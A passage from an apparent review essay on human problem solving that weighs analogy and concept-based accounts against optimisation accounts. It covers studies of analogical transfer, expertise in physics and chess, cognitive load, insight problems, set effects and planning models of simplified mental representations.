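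The matching then goes as follows.

1. The program pairs identical relations wherever it finds them. "Surround", "one-route" and "prevent" have one partner each. "Destroy" occurs once in the story and twice in the problem, so the villages could correspond to the tissue or to the tumour.
2. It checks the pairs for consistency. Each object can have only one counterpart, and when two relations match, whatever they connect must match too. Pairing the villages with the tumour conflicts with "surround", "one-route" and "prevent".
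3. It combines compatible pairs into larger mappings and scores them. The mapping of villages to tissue contains four matching relations, and the rival mapping contains one. The scoring also gives extra credit to relations that a higher-order relation ties together, a preference that Gentner calls systematicity. The winner pairs the army with the rays, the fortress with the tumour and the villages with the tissue.
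4. It carries over whatever the problem lacks. In the story, the general divides the army into small groups, the groups converge on the fortress, and this makes the capture possible. With the counterparts filled in, the doctor divides the rays into weak ones, which converge on the tumour and destroy it.

"Capture" and "destroy" have no match in the first step because they are different relations. The theory allows for redescribing both as a more general relation, such as "overcome". The last step yields only a conjecture, which the solver still has to adapt. Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat adaptation as distinct from mapping. Here it takes some work, since a ray doesn't divide as an army does, and the solver may have to use several ray machines. Duncker found that more people solved the problem when he replaced the word "rays" with "particles", presumably because particles are easier to imagine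 dividing.

The result also depends on how someone writes the descriptions, which is Goodman's worry about similarity again. Gick and Holyoak point out that the mines threaten the army itself. If a description included this, the army would be destroyed while the rays destroy something else, so their roles would no longer match. They therefore tested whether the deeper relations matter by changing them. In another version of the story, the dictator wants a parade that the whole country can see at once, and the general still splits his army and sends it down all the roads. The solution is almost word for word the same, but nobody is attacking anything. Of the 45 people who read this version, 49% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of those who read the attack version. So the matching relations helped, as the theory predicts. But about half of the parade group found the solution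 despite a much poorer match, perhaps by applying the general's solution directly.

Some analogies seem to work without any matching relation between the objects. Oberholzer, Trench and colleagues (2018), in *Analogies Without Commonalities?*, gave 60 students pairs of sentences whose actions have little in common, such as "Dolores hung garlic on the house door" and "Dolores lit a candle in the basement". When the instructions presented the pairs as analogies, students described the second event using the category that fitted the first (here, superstition) in 52% of cases, against 5.7% when an unrelated sentence came first. In a second experiment, 36 students decided whether the pairs were analogous. They accepted 69% of the analogies and used the category in 57% of the cases they accepted. A familiar category changed how people saw the second event in these experiments, but they had no problem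 to solve.

### Failing to notice the analogy

In the fortress experiments described so far, people had a hint that the story might help. Without that hint, most people fail to use the story, which is the main difficulty for the view that people solve problems by applying abstract concepts.

Gick and Holyoak had 27 people memorise three stories, supposedly as a test of memory, with the fortress story between two irrelevant ones. Everyone then tried to solve the radiation problem. Of the 12 people who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 (92%) found the converging-rays solution. Of the 15 who were not told, three (20%) found it, and judging by their comments, perhaps only one of them had used the story. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, so the second group did worse because they didn't think to use it.

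In another experiment, 17 people memorised only the fortress story. Seven found the solution without a hint and six more found it after a hint. Working on the problem first didn't make people more likely to notice that the story was relevant. Of 20 people who tried the problem, memorised the story and then tried again, seven found the solution on the second attempt and six others only after a hint.

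Children show a similar pattern, Holyoak told The MIT Press Reader. He and his students told children about a genie who rolls up his magic carpet and sends jewels through it from one bottle to another. The children then had to move balls from one bowl to another that was out of reach, using objects that included a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old rolled up the paper without a hint. Ten- to twelve-year-olds almost always succeeded, at least after a hint.

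Later experiments often found even less unprompted transfer. In Bauernschmidt's replication, reported in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who read no story. Cushen (2012) writes in *Analogical Problem Solving* that analogy is often used to explain creative problem solving but is rarely observed.

In *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, Hashemi and Tubau (2025) tested whether the analogy works because of the story's spatial layout, since many of Gick and Holyoak's participants had mentioned the roads that run out "like spokes on a wheel". They gave 64 students the usual story and 64 others a version without the two sentences that describe the layout, and asked both groups to summarise it. Before a hint, 5% and 6% solved the radiation problem, no better than the 8% of Gick and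 Holyoak's students who had read no story. After the hint, another 31% of those who had read the full story solved it, compared with 14% of the others. The layout helped people apply the story once they knew it was relevant, but it didn't help them think of the story without a hint.

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* offers an explanation. Its experiments found that the similarities that remind people of an earlier case differ from those that make a good analogy. Whether people recall a case depends a lot on surface details. For example, a tumour is more likely to remind someone of a hospital than of a siege, even if the siege would make a good analogy.

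People's success therefore depends largely on the hint. From it they learn that something they have just read is useful, and with only three stories to consider they can try each in turn, as Gick and Holyoak acknowledge. Outside the laboratory, nobody gives them such a short list. These results are strong evidence against any version of the concept account in which people routinely solve new problems by recalling deep parallels from distant subjects.

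However, the experiments give the optimisation account little support. People who miss the fortress analogy don't seem to search systematically through the possible treatments instead. Duncker's participants mostly proposed operating or inserting a tube (40%), or sending the rays down an open passage (29%). Both may well be familiar ideas about how doctors reach the stomach.

### Learning the schema from more than one case

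People may fail to recall the story because they store it as a story about a fortress. If so, learning the relational schema it shares with other problems (many weak forces converging on one point) should help them.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to teach the schema from a single story. They had people summarise the story, or added a statement of its principle or a diagram, but none of these helped much. Then they gave people two stories with the same kind of solution and asked how the stories were alike. Many people worked out a schema while answering, and those with better schemas were more likely to solve the radiation problem. With two stories, the statements and diagrams helped a great deal. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), summarising this work, report that two stories led to more solutions than one, both before and after a hint.

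The link between good schemas and good solutions could partly reflect ability, since people who quickly see what two stories share may also be good at the radiation problem. Ability doesn't explain why people given two stories did better than people given one, because the experimenters decided who got two. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing examples the best-established way to promote transfer based on relations.

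People can also invent the second case themselves. In another experiment by Hashemi and Tubau, 80 students read the fortress story and then invented a problem with an analogous solution. Of those who read the full version, 63% then solved the radiation problem without a hint, compared with 43% of those whose version left out the layout. The table compares results for the full story.

| Before the radiation problem | People | Solved it without a hint | Solved it in total, including after a hint |
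|---|---|---|---|
| No story (Gick and Holyoak) | 50 | 8% | no hint given |
| Memorised the story (Gick and Holyoak) | 17 | 41% | 76% |
| Summarised it (Hashemi and Tubau) | 64 | 5% | 36% |
| Drew it (Hashemi and Tubau) | 50 | 16% | 50% |
| Invented a similar problem (Hashemi and Tubau) | 40 | 63% | 75% |

The last three rows come from separate studies with different students, so the comparison is weaker than if one group had been randomly divided. Still, a rise from 5% to 63% is hard to attribute to differences between students. Half of the inventors produced a problem and a solution that both matched the fortress story. With the full layout, 18 of these 20 students solved the radiation problem without a hint, compared with seven of the 20 whose problem or solution didn't match. Differences in ability may again explain part of that gap.

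In one experiment, people solved riddles by analogy without being given hints or invented problems. Bieth, Kenett and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer*, gave 99 French speakers two pairs of riddles. In one riddle, a man asks a barman for water, the barman points a shotgun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The solution is that the man had hiccups. The other riddle in the pair describes a different situation in which someone threatening turns out to be helping. Participants solved 15.6% of the riddles that came first in a pair (30 of 192 attempts) and 34% of those that came second (65 of 191), although they had ten minutes for the first and only four for the second. Nobody told them that the riddles were related, but those who failed the first riddle learned its solution before they saw the second.

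Some of the gain could come from practice with riddles in general. People solved 11% of first riddles in the earlier pair and 20% in the later pair, a difference that may be due to chance. But they solved about 35% of second riddles in the later pair, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Bieth and colleagues also looked for signs of the concept in how participants related words. Participants rated how closely 190 pairs of words were related, once before trying the first riddle and again after trying it but before hearing its solution. Independent judges had marked which pairs would help with the riddle. Participants whose ratings came to connect the helpful words more closely were more likely to solve the analogous riddle later. Changes in these ratings did not significantly predict success on an unrelated riddle. The effects were small, and a larger follow-up study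 didn't include a second riddle, so nobody has yet replicated the link between the ratings and later success.

### Carrying over a concept without noticing

In some tasks, an earlier solution influences how people solve a later problem even when they don't see the connection between the two. Navarrete-Ulloa and Trench (2025), in *Transfer Across Episodes of Analogical Reasoning*, used analogies between strings of letters and digits. If aab12aab becomes baa12baa, what should cde12cde become? Two rules fit the example equally well. Moving the last letter of each group of letters to the front gives ecd12ecd, and reversing each group gives edc12edc.

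In one experiment, 231 students rated answers to one problem, then divided 100 points among the possible answers to a second problem. The "move to the front" answer received an average of 54 points from students whose first problem had used that rule, 28 from those whose first problem had used reversal, and 27 from those who had started with an unrelated word analogy.

A further experiment replaced the first problem with a 15-second animation of a circle, a square and a triangle changing places. Students now rated each answer separately out of 100, and the "move to the front" answer averaged 58 after an animation of that movement and 45 after one of a reversal. Only about a third of the students who had watched either movement reported thinking of the animation while working on the problem. Among the rest, those who had seen a shape move to the front still rated that answer higher than those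 who had only seen the shapes tremble (63 against 41).

A recently seen pattern therefore affected the students' choice between two answers, though nothing in the problem made either one better. But the students rated the answers minutes after seeing the pattern, and in the first of these experiments both tasks used strings of letters and digits. Someone who uses a remembered siege to solve a problem about a tumour has to connect two much less similar situations.

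### Analogies outside the laboratory

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories. He found that scientists made three to fifteen analogies in a one-hour meeting without being prompted. Nearly all of these analogies came from biology, often from work on the same organism or a related one. The scientists used distant comparisons mainly to explain an idea to someone else.

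Beginners seem to rely on close analogies too. Catrambone and Holyoak cite several studies in which people learning statistics, programming or word processing used earlier examples to guide them through new problems. The concept account therefore looks stronger for problems that share both surface details and underlying structure with familiar ones. Experts may be able to use analogies between problems that look different, since they tend to group problems by the principle that solves them.

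Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette also argued that laboratory experiments underestimate people by making them retrieve an analogy that someone else chose. When they asked people to think up their own analogies for a government's budget deficit, most of the suggestions came from subjects other than politics and economics. People can evidently draw analogies from distant subjects when they try. But asking for analogies is a strong hint, so this doesn't show that people would think of such analogies while trying to solve a problem.

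None of these experiments can measure how often people solve everyday problems by analogy. The experimenter picks a useful story, presents it shortly before the problem, and counts only solutions that match it. A participant who draws on some other memory may be counted as having used no analogy, or as having used the story. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants found the converging-rays solution and credited an advertisement he had once read about a company that mends expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers at the filament from all sides. He could also match the fortress to the tumour when the experimenter asked, so it is unclear which analogy came first.

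Recordings of scientists at work capture the analogies people choose for themselves, but they also leave unclear whether the analogy came before the idea. A biologist who compares two genes while proposing an experiment may have thought of the experiment first and added the comparison to persuade colleagues.

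## Studies of experts, learners and sudden insight

The idea that experts group problems by the principle that solves them comes mainly from one small study. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems, typed on cards, by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first.

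Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the PhD students and 8.6 for the undergraduates), and both made nearly the same piles again on a second try. But the two groups sorted the problems differently. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the PhD students paired two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved using the conservation of energy. The two groups shared only five of the 20 categories.

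In a follow-up, two physicists and two students thought aloud while choosing an approach. In one problem, a block falls from a height onto a spring. One physicist suspected that conservation of energy applied as soon as she read that the block fell, then checked the rest of the text against that idea. On average, she first named a principle after reading a fifth of a problem. One student thought of gravity (F = Mg) because something was falling and of the spring equation (F = −kx) because there was a spring, and set the two forces equal.

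The student's method gives the wrong answer. Suppose a 1-kilogram block falls 0.4 metres onto a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and take gravitational acceleration as 10 metres per second squared. Setting the spring's force equal to the block's weight gives a compression of 0.1 metres, which is where the block would rest if someone lowered it gently. Conservation of energy gives a maximum compression of 0.4 metres, because a falling block keeps moving past that point. The concept account predicts this kind of error, in which someone applies a familiar idea that fits the problem badly.

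When eight experts and eight novices circled the words they used to judge how hard a problem would be, the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't seem to lie in which words they notice.

But sorting cards isn't solving problems. The PhD students spent longer on the first sort than the undergraduates (45 seconds per problem against 30), so some of them may have searched for a solution first and then sorted by what they found. The physicist who named principles so early is evidence against this, but she is only one person.

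### Repeating the sorting study

Later researchers have had trouble getting such a clear result. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh (2016) gave sorting tasks to 403 students in three introductory courses. One class of 109 received the seven original problems that survive, mixed with 18 others. The table shows the percentage of people who used each category.

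| Category | Novices in 1981 (8 people) | Experts in 1981 (8 people) | Mason and Singh's class, seven original problems (109 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | 0% | 19% |
| Pulleys | 38% | 0% | 16% |
| Newton's second law | 0% | 75% | 18% |
| Energy principles | 0% | 75% | 31% |

The comparison is rough because people in 1981 had 24 problems in which to find an inclined plane, while this column covers only seven. That difference can't explain why a sizeable share of these beginners used categories that none of the 1981 novices used. Mason and Singh suggest that the earlier volunteers may have forgotten some of their physics.

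Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, compared how beginners from a calculus-based course, 21 graduate students and seven professors categorised physics problems. Graduate students, who had served as the "experts" in Chi and colleagues' study, performed much worse than the professors, and their results overlapped a good deal with the beginners'.

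In *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012), Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems. Most of the variation was unrelated to expertise. Some people in both groups preferred a few large piles, and others preferred many small ones. Physics education researchers also told Wolf and colleagues informally that attempts to repeat the 1981 result fail more often than not and then go unpublished. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) still describes the method as "notoriously difficult to replicate".

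An earlier attempt by Veldhuis may explain why. He asked 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors to sort four sets of problems. Two sets were ordinary textbook problems, and he could draw no conclusion from them. In the other two he crossed objects with principles, so that each problem had exactly one object and one principle. The professors did sort these problems by principle. The novices' sorting was more complicated than sorting by objects.

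Experts probably do rely on principles more than novices, but the difference is one of degree and shows up best on problems designed to reveal it. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface resemblance clearly worsened even experts' judgements about which problems have similar solutions.

### What chess players remember

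Studies of chess players give firmer results. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did far worse. Yet the masters had considered about as many possibilities as the weaker players when choosing a move.

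Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. After five seconds the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. On these boards all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage, so the master didn't just have a better memory.

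Chase and Simon proposed that players store familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks". If short-term memory holds about five items and a master recalls 20 pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces. They proposed that players also link some chunks to moves that tend to be good when the pieces are arranged that way, which would let a master see a promising move without searching for it.

Three players is a tiny sample, and the result for random boards was overstated. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, gathered 55 experiments on chess, music, programming and other skills. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of them. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Sala and Gobet argue that a few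 small chunks survive scrambling by chance, and that experts know more such chunks. An expert who relied only on large-scale concepts, such as the name of an opening, would recall a scrambled board no better than a novice.

This supports the view that experts recognise patterns, but not that the patterns are very abstract. Players recall mirror-image positions less well, even though the pieces still attack and defend one another in the same way. Chunks therefore seem to be tied to particular squares. Masters are usually estimated to have about 50,000 chunks, which are closer to a large collection of instances than to a set of relational schemas like the one behind the fortress story.

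Recognition is also compatible with optimisation at an earlier stage. *Optimal forgetting* models memory as a neural network that learns to compress chess positions. As the model gained expertise, its accuracy rose much faster on real positions than on random ones, as it does in people. Chunks could be the result of years of optimising, which would make the master's quick recognition a case of amortised optimisation.

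### What comparing experts with novices can show

Experts differ from novices in more than the concepts they use. They have had years of training, know more facts, and are the people who did well enough to carry on. Any of these could produce a difference in sorting or memory.

Mason and Singh's data contain an example of selection. Students in the calculus-based course put 34% of problems into good categories, compared with 19% for students in an algebra-based course. The two courses covered almost the same mechanics in the same order, but the first is taken mostly by future engineers and physicists and the second mostly by people heading for health professions. If two groups of beginners can differ this much, part of the gap between beginners and professors must also come from differences in the kind of people who become professors.

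Comparing people with themselves is safer. The random boards allow this, because the same master remembers real positions well and random ones badly. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes a stronger test by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, who gave players positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they never played. The players were about one standard deviation better at remembering positions and choosing moves in their own openings. A grandmaster played like an ordinary master in unfamiliar openings. Talent and general practice are the same in both cases, so specific knowledge must account for most of that difference. It doesn't account for all of a grandmaster's skill, because master-level play is still very good.

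Even this does not show how the knowledge helps. Someone who knows an opening might recognise the right move, or might search just as much but evaluate the resulting positions better.

### Chasing a goal and missing the pattern

The Australian psychologist John Sweller found that solving many problems is often not a good way to acquire concepts. In experiments from 1982, he and two students asked undergraduates to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. To get from 20 to 64, for instance, they had to go through 60, 31 and 93. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two moves. Nearly everyone solved the problems, but very few noticed this rule.

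In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), Sweller argued that means-ends analysis takes up so much mental capacity that too little remains for learning a schema. People can also keep track of subgoals and the differences between the current state and the goal without noticing what successive problems have in common.

One remedy is to remove the goal. Suppose a car accelerates steadily from rest and covers 100 metres in 10 seconds. In the usual exercise, the student has to find its final speed. A student who works backwards looks for an equation containing final speed, sees that it also contains the acceleration, and makes finding the acceleration a subgoal. In the goal-free version, the instruction is only to "calculate whatever you can". The student can start with the average speed of 10 metres per second, then calculate the final speed of 20 metres per second, and then the acceleration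 of 2 metres per second squared. At each step the student only has to work out what follows from the numbers already on the page.

Sweller and others found that people who practised on goal-free problems in geometry and mechanics later worked forwards more often, as experts do. Sweller and Marvin Levine also found that people who knew where the exit of a maze was learned less about the rule for reaching it. In 1996 Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak tested the idea with a simulated water tank, in which students changed inputs such as salt to control the water quality. Students who had a specific target from the start learned less about how the tank worked than those who explored first, and did worse when the target changed.

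Another explanation for the tank result is that students without a target may run experiments, changing one input at a time, while those with a target just try to hit it. Later work on computer-based discovery learning partly supports both explanations. Students with a vague problem-solving goal ran more controlled experiments than students with a specific one, but this difference disappeared when the goal was to learn something. Whether the goal was to solve a problem or to learn, students with vague goals still got better results for the mental effort they put in, as Sweller's theory would predict.

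People can solve a series of problems efficiently without learning the concept that connects them, and reaching the goal can interfere with learning it. This is a difficulty for the strong version of the view that people solve problems by applying abstract concepts, since these students succeeded without the concept. It also makes it less surprising that Gick and Holyoak's participants learned more from comparing two stories than from reading one.

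### The nine-dot problem

Sudden insight seems to be the best case for the concept account, because the solver gets stuck and then abruptly sees the problem differently. In the standard example, people try to draw four straight lines through all nine dots in a three-by-three grid without lifting the pen, and most fail.

In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row and past its end. The second cuts back diagonally through the middle dots of the right column and bottom row until it is below the left column. The third goes up that column to the top left dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the bottom right. The lines have to leave the square, which hardly anyone tries.

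Stellan Ohlsson's representational change theory, from 1992, explains insight by how people describe a problem to themselves. Their first description brings some moves to mind but not others, and they get stuck if the moves they need are missing. They get unstuck by dropping an assumption, seeing an object as something else, or adding information they had ignored. An ordinary search may then find the solution quickly. In the nine-dot problem, people have to drop the assumption that lines must stay inside the square of dots.

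Ohlsson, Günther Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory in 1999 with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. Solvers had to make each equation true by moving one stick. To repair IV = III + III, they could move the stick on the left of the V to its right, which gives VI. To repair III = III + III, they had to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign. People found the second kind much harder, as the theory predicts, because they assume that only the numbers can change. Both solutions take one move, so search depth can't explain the difference.

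In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a different explanation. In their account, people choose whichever line covers the most new dots and check whether they are covering dots fast enough to finish. They look for a new kind of move only when they are not. The table shows the progress of a solver who goes round the outside of the square.

| Line | Dots left before it | Dots needed per remaining line | New dots it covers |
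|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On this account, the problem is hard because the bad moves look good. Everything seems fine until the last line, and then the solver starts again, probably with another route that also seems fine for three lines.

The theories differ on which hints should help. If people failed only because they assumed that the lines must stay inside the square, telling them otherwise should be enough. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people in 1981 that they could leave the square, and most still failed. MacGregor and colleagues gave people the first line of a solution. Some got a row that extended beyond the square, which shows that lines can leave it, and others got a diagonal that stayed inside. A solver who starts with the row can still cover two new dots with each of the next two lines,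 but one who starts with the diagonal and stays inside the square cannot cover enough new dots with the third line, and so discovers sooner that the approach is failing. More of the people given the diagonal solved the problem, as progress monitoring predicts. If the assumption about the square were the whole difficulty, the row should have helped more.

The same team got a similar result in 2002 with an eight-coin problem. People had to move two coins so that every coin touched exactly three others, which requires stacking coins on top of others. Fewer people solved it when the starting layout allowed moves on the flat table that seemed to make progress. Ormerod and colleagues accepted that people also wrongly assume the coins must stay flat, but argued that the search for progress leads them to make this assumption.

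Other results favour representational change. Gary Jones compared the theories in 2003 on a puzzle about getting a car out of a crowded car park, with no limit on the number of moves. He found some support for both, but representational change predicted performance better. Trina Kershaw and Ohlsson concluded in 2004 that the nine-dot problem is hard for several reasons, including people's reluctance to turn a line where there is no dot. In 2014 Michael Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich gave people hints about the route and the turning points, which made them draw outside the square sooner and solve the problem more often. In their model, which combines the theories, people search with simple rules, get stuck, change how they see the problem, and then need help narrowing the much larger search space that results.

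Combining the two theories seems about right, because they mostly explain different parts of the process. MacGregor and colleagues explain when people start looking for a new kind of move, and Ohlsson explains what they have to change to find one. Progress monitoring is closer to satisficing than to full optimisation, since the solver maximises one line at a time and accepts any line that meets the standard.

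It also needs a measure of progress, and some problems have none. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Roitblat describes a drawer of black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and asks how many someone must take out to be certain of a matching pair. Many people start calculating with the ratio, which is irrelevant. The answer is three, because with two colours any three socks include a pair. Solvers can't track their progress here as they could by counting the dots that remain.

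### Sticking to a practised method

An assumption can also come from practice. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out amounts of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems with this solution, people had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people who hadn't practised almost always used the short one.

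In *Rethinking Bounded Rationality*, Egidi describes a similar effect in a card game called Target the Two, in which two players cooperate and earn more if they finish in fewer moves. Two strategies work. Each is better than the other for about a third of the possible starting hands, and they tie on the rest. Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo trained some pairs on hands that favoured the first strategy and others on hands that favoured the second, then gave everyone the same random hands. The pairs still preferred the strategy they had learned, and many never used the other. The effect was weaker when Egidi repeated the experiment with people playing alone, so difficulty in coordinating with a partner explains only part of it.

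Egidi thinks people get trapped because they group situations too coarsely. He illustrates this with a square of four tiles, in which a player may swap the two tiles in any row or column. The goal is A and B on top, with D and C below. A simple method is to move A into place first, then B, then the others. Suppose the square starts with D and B on top and C and A below. Following Egidi's rules for this method, the player solves it in four moves by swapping the right column, the top row, the right column again and the bottom row. Swapping the bottom row and then the left column would solve it in two. Egidi argues that changing any single rule in the method makes it worse overall, so to improve, the player has to stop thinking about one tile at a time.

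The concept account predicts this kind of fixation, whereas explicit optimisation predicts that people switch to a better method, especially when they earn more for fewer moves, as Egidi's players did. A defender of optimisation can reply that looking for a better method also takes time and effort. Avoiding two or three unnecessary pours is hardly worth a minute's thought, and a player who has one decent strategy may reasonably not bother to learn another.

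One of Luchins's problems tests the reply that people stick to a practised method only to save effort. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The practised method gives 42, so it fails, but 28 − 3 works. If people were only saving effort, they should have looked for another method when the old one failed and found it almost at once, as people without practice did. Many of the practised people failed to solve the problem.

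Chess players show the same thing while trying to do better. In 2008 Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players a position with a well-known way to checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar mate said they were looking for a quicker one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the mate they already had. The familiar pattern was steering their search. Saving effort doesn't explain this, because the players had not stopped searching.

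## Planning experiments that compare models with people's choices

The eye movements of Bilalić's chess players don't show how the players pictured the position or how many moves ahead they looked. Psychologists study these questions by writing planning models as computer programs, giving people the same task, and comparing each program's predictions with people's moves, memories and eye movements. To write such a program, a programmer must specify an objective, a way of representing the task and a search method, so these models avoid much of the vagueness that lets either account explain any result.

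### Choosing what to leave out

One of these models gives both accounts a role. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call it value-guided construal in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. A construal is the simplified version of a task that a person represents while planning. For example, someone rearranging a living room might think about what happens when they pull the coffee table but ignore what happens when they back into the couch.

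In the model, a task contains a set of possible cause-and-effect relationships, φ₁ to φ_N. Each one gives the probability of every next state, given the present state and an action. For the couch, the relationship is that anyone who tries to walk through it stays where they are. A construal c is any subset of these relationships. Multiplying the probabilities from the chosen relationships, and rescaling them to add up to one, gives the rules of the simplified task. The simplified task has the same states, actions and objective as the real one.

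The model then runs two loops, one inside the other.

1. The outer loop picks a construal c.
2. The inner loop finds π_c, the plan that would be best if nothing outside the construal existed.
3. The model tries π_c in the real task, with every effect in place. The expected result is U(π_c).
4. It subtracts one point for each effect in the construal, and the outer loop moves on to the next subset.

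The score is the "value of representation":

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where |c| is the number of effects in c. This is a resource-rational model in which the only cost of thinking is the size of the representation.

In a small example maze, the goal is six squares to the right of the start. Obstacle A fills one square halfway along the row between them, and obstacle B is in a far corner. As in the model, the player loses one point per move, even when bumping into something, and each later move counts for 99% as much as the one before. A player who plans without A walks up to it and keeps pushing forever, losing 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. A player who includes A goes round it in eight moves and loses 7.7 points.

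| Obstacles in the construal | What happens in the real maze | U(π_c) | Cost of the construal | VOR(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | Eight moves | −7.7 | 1 | −8.7 |
| B | Stuck at A | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | Eight moves | −7.7 | 2 | −9.7 |

Representing either obstacle subtracts one point. Representing A saves about 92 points and representing B saves none, so the best construal contains only A. Ho and colleagues assume that people usually pick the best construal. With the setting they used, a player is about 22,000 times as likely to represent A alone as to represent both obstacles.

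This is a concept only in a weak sense, because the player selects some obstacles and ignores others without classifying the maze or recalling an earlier one. Evidence for value-guided construal therefore suggests that people simplify problems to suit an objective, but it has little bearing on whether they solve them by analogy.

### The maze experiments

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 161 people who each moved a dot through twelve mazes. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross of walls in the centre and seven other obstacles. People earned ten cents for each maze they finished without delay. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. A construal could include any combination of the seven obstacles, so there were 128 possible construals, and the program computed a plan for each. People generally reported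 more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the model.

People might simply have noticed whatever was near their path. To check, the team designed four mazes with "critical" obstacles, which are far from the best route but still affect the choice of route, for example by blocking what would otherwise be a good alternative. This time the obstacles disappeared as soon as people started moving, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles, one in its true position and one in a false position, and had to pick the correct one. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

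Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One watched for a red dot, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier player's route. These groups' memory of the mazes did not fully account for what the planners remembered. In another version, before setting off, people had to reveal hidden obstacles by moving the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones they revealed.

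Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors. Two came from programs that search through possible routes with the whole maze represented, and might come across some obstacles as a side effect of the search. Others measured the distance from each obstacle to the start, the goal, the walls or the player's path. The table shows how much worse the fit became when the team removed one predictor and kept the rest. The numbers are changes in AIC, a measure of misfit that penalises extra predictors, so a higher number means the predictor mattered more.

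| Measure | Value-guided construal | Distance from the path taken or the best path | Better of the two search programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1,080 | 30 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | 1 |
| Correct recall, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | −1 |
| Revealing an obstacle, original mazes | 292 | 163 | 95 |
| Revealing an obstacle, critical mazes | 181 | 15 | 13 |

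In the original mazes, an obstacle's distance from the path mattered more for awareness than its value to the plan. The evidence for value-guided construal comes mainly from the critical mazes, where distance and value make different predictions. The table also somewhat understates the search programs' contribution, because when two predictors overlap, removing one lets the other explain some of the same variation.

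Ho and colleagues claim that people's construals look like the best ones. They say explicitly that their procedure of trying every construal is not meant to describe what goes on in people's heads. Their account is therefore as-if optimisation, applied to the choice of representation.

### Adding obstacles on the way

It is hard to see how a person could carry out the optimisation literally. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that scoring a construal exactly means finding out how well its plan would work with every obstacle in place. A person would have to use the full representation repeatedly, although the construal was supposed to let them avoid it. In a maze with seven obstacles, planning once with all seven is far less work than planning with each of the 128 subsets and testing every plan. I. J. Good's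 proposal about the time and effort of deliberation had much the same problem.

Their alternative, the just-in-time model, never compares construals. It works like this:

1. Start with only the player, the goal and the central walls, which are the same in every maze.
2. Plan a route to the goal using what is in the representation so far. The program uses a search method with some randomness, which favours squares that seem close to the goal.
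3. Imagine taking one step along the route, and look at the real maze to see whether anything occupies the next square.
4. If an obstacle is there, add it to the representation and plan a new route from the current position.
5. Forget some of the obstacles that haven't mattered for a while, then go back to step 3 until the route reaches the goal.

Adding a third obstacle, C, in the square directly above A in the small maze shows where the models differ. Going below A still takes eight moves, but going above it now takes ten. Value-guided construal includes C, because a player who represents only A thinks both routes are equally good, and half the time she will take the upper one and get stuck. Representing only A therefore has a value of −54.9, compared with −9.7 for representing both A and C. A just-in-time player walks towards the goal, meets A and picks a way round. She adds C to her representation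 only if she goes above A and meets it, in which case she finishes in ten moves instead of eight.

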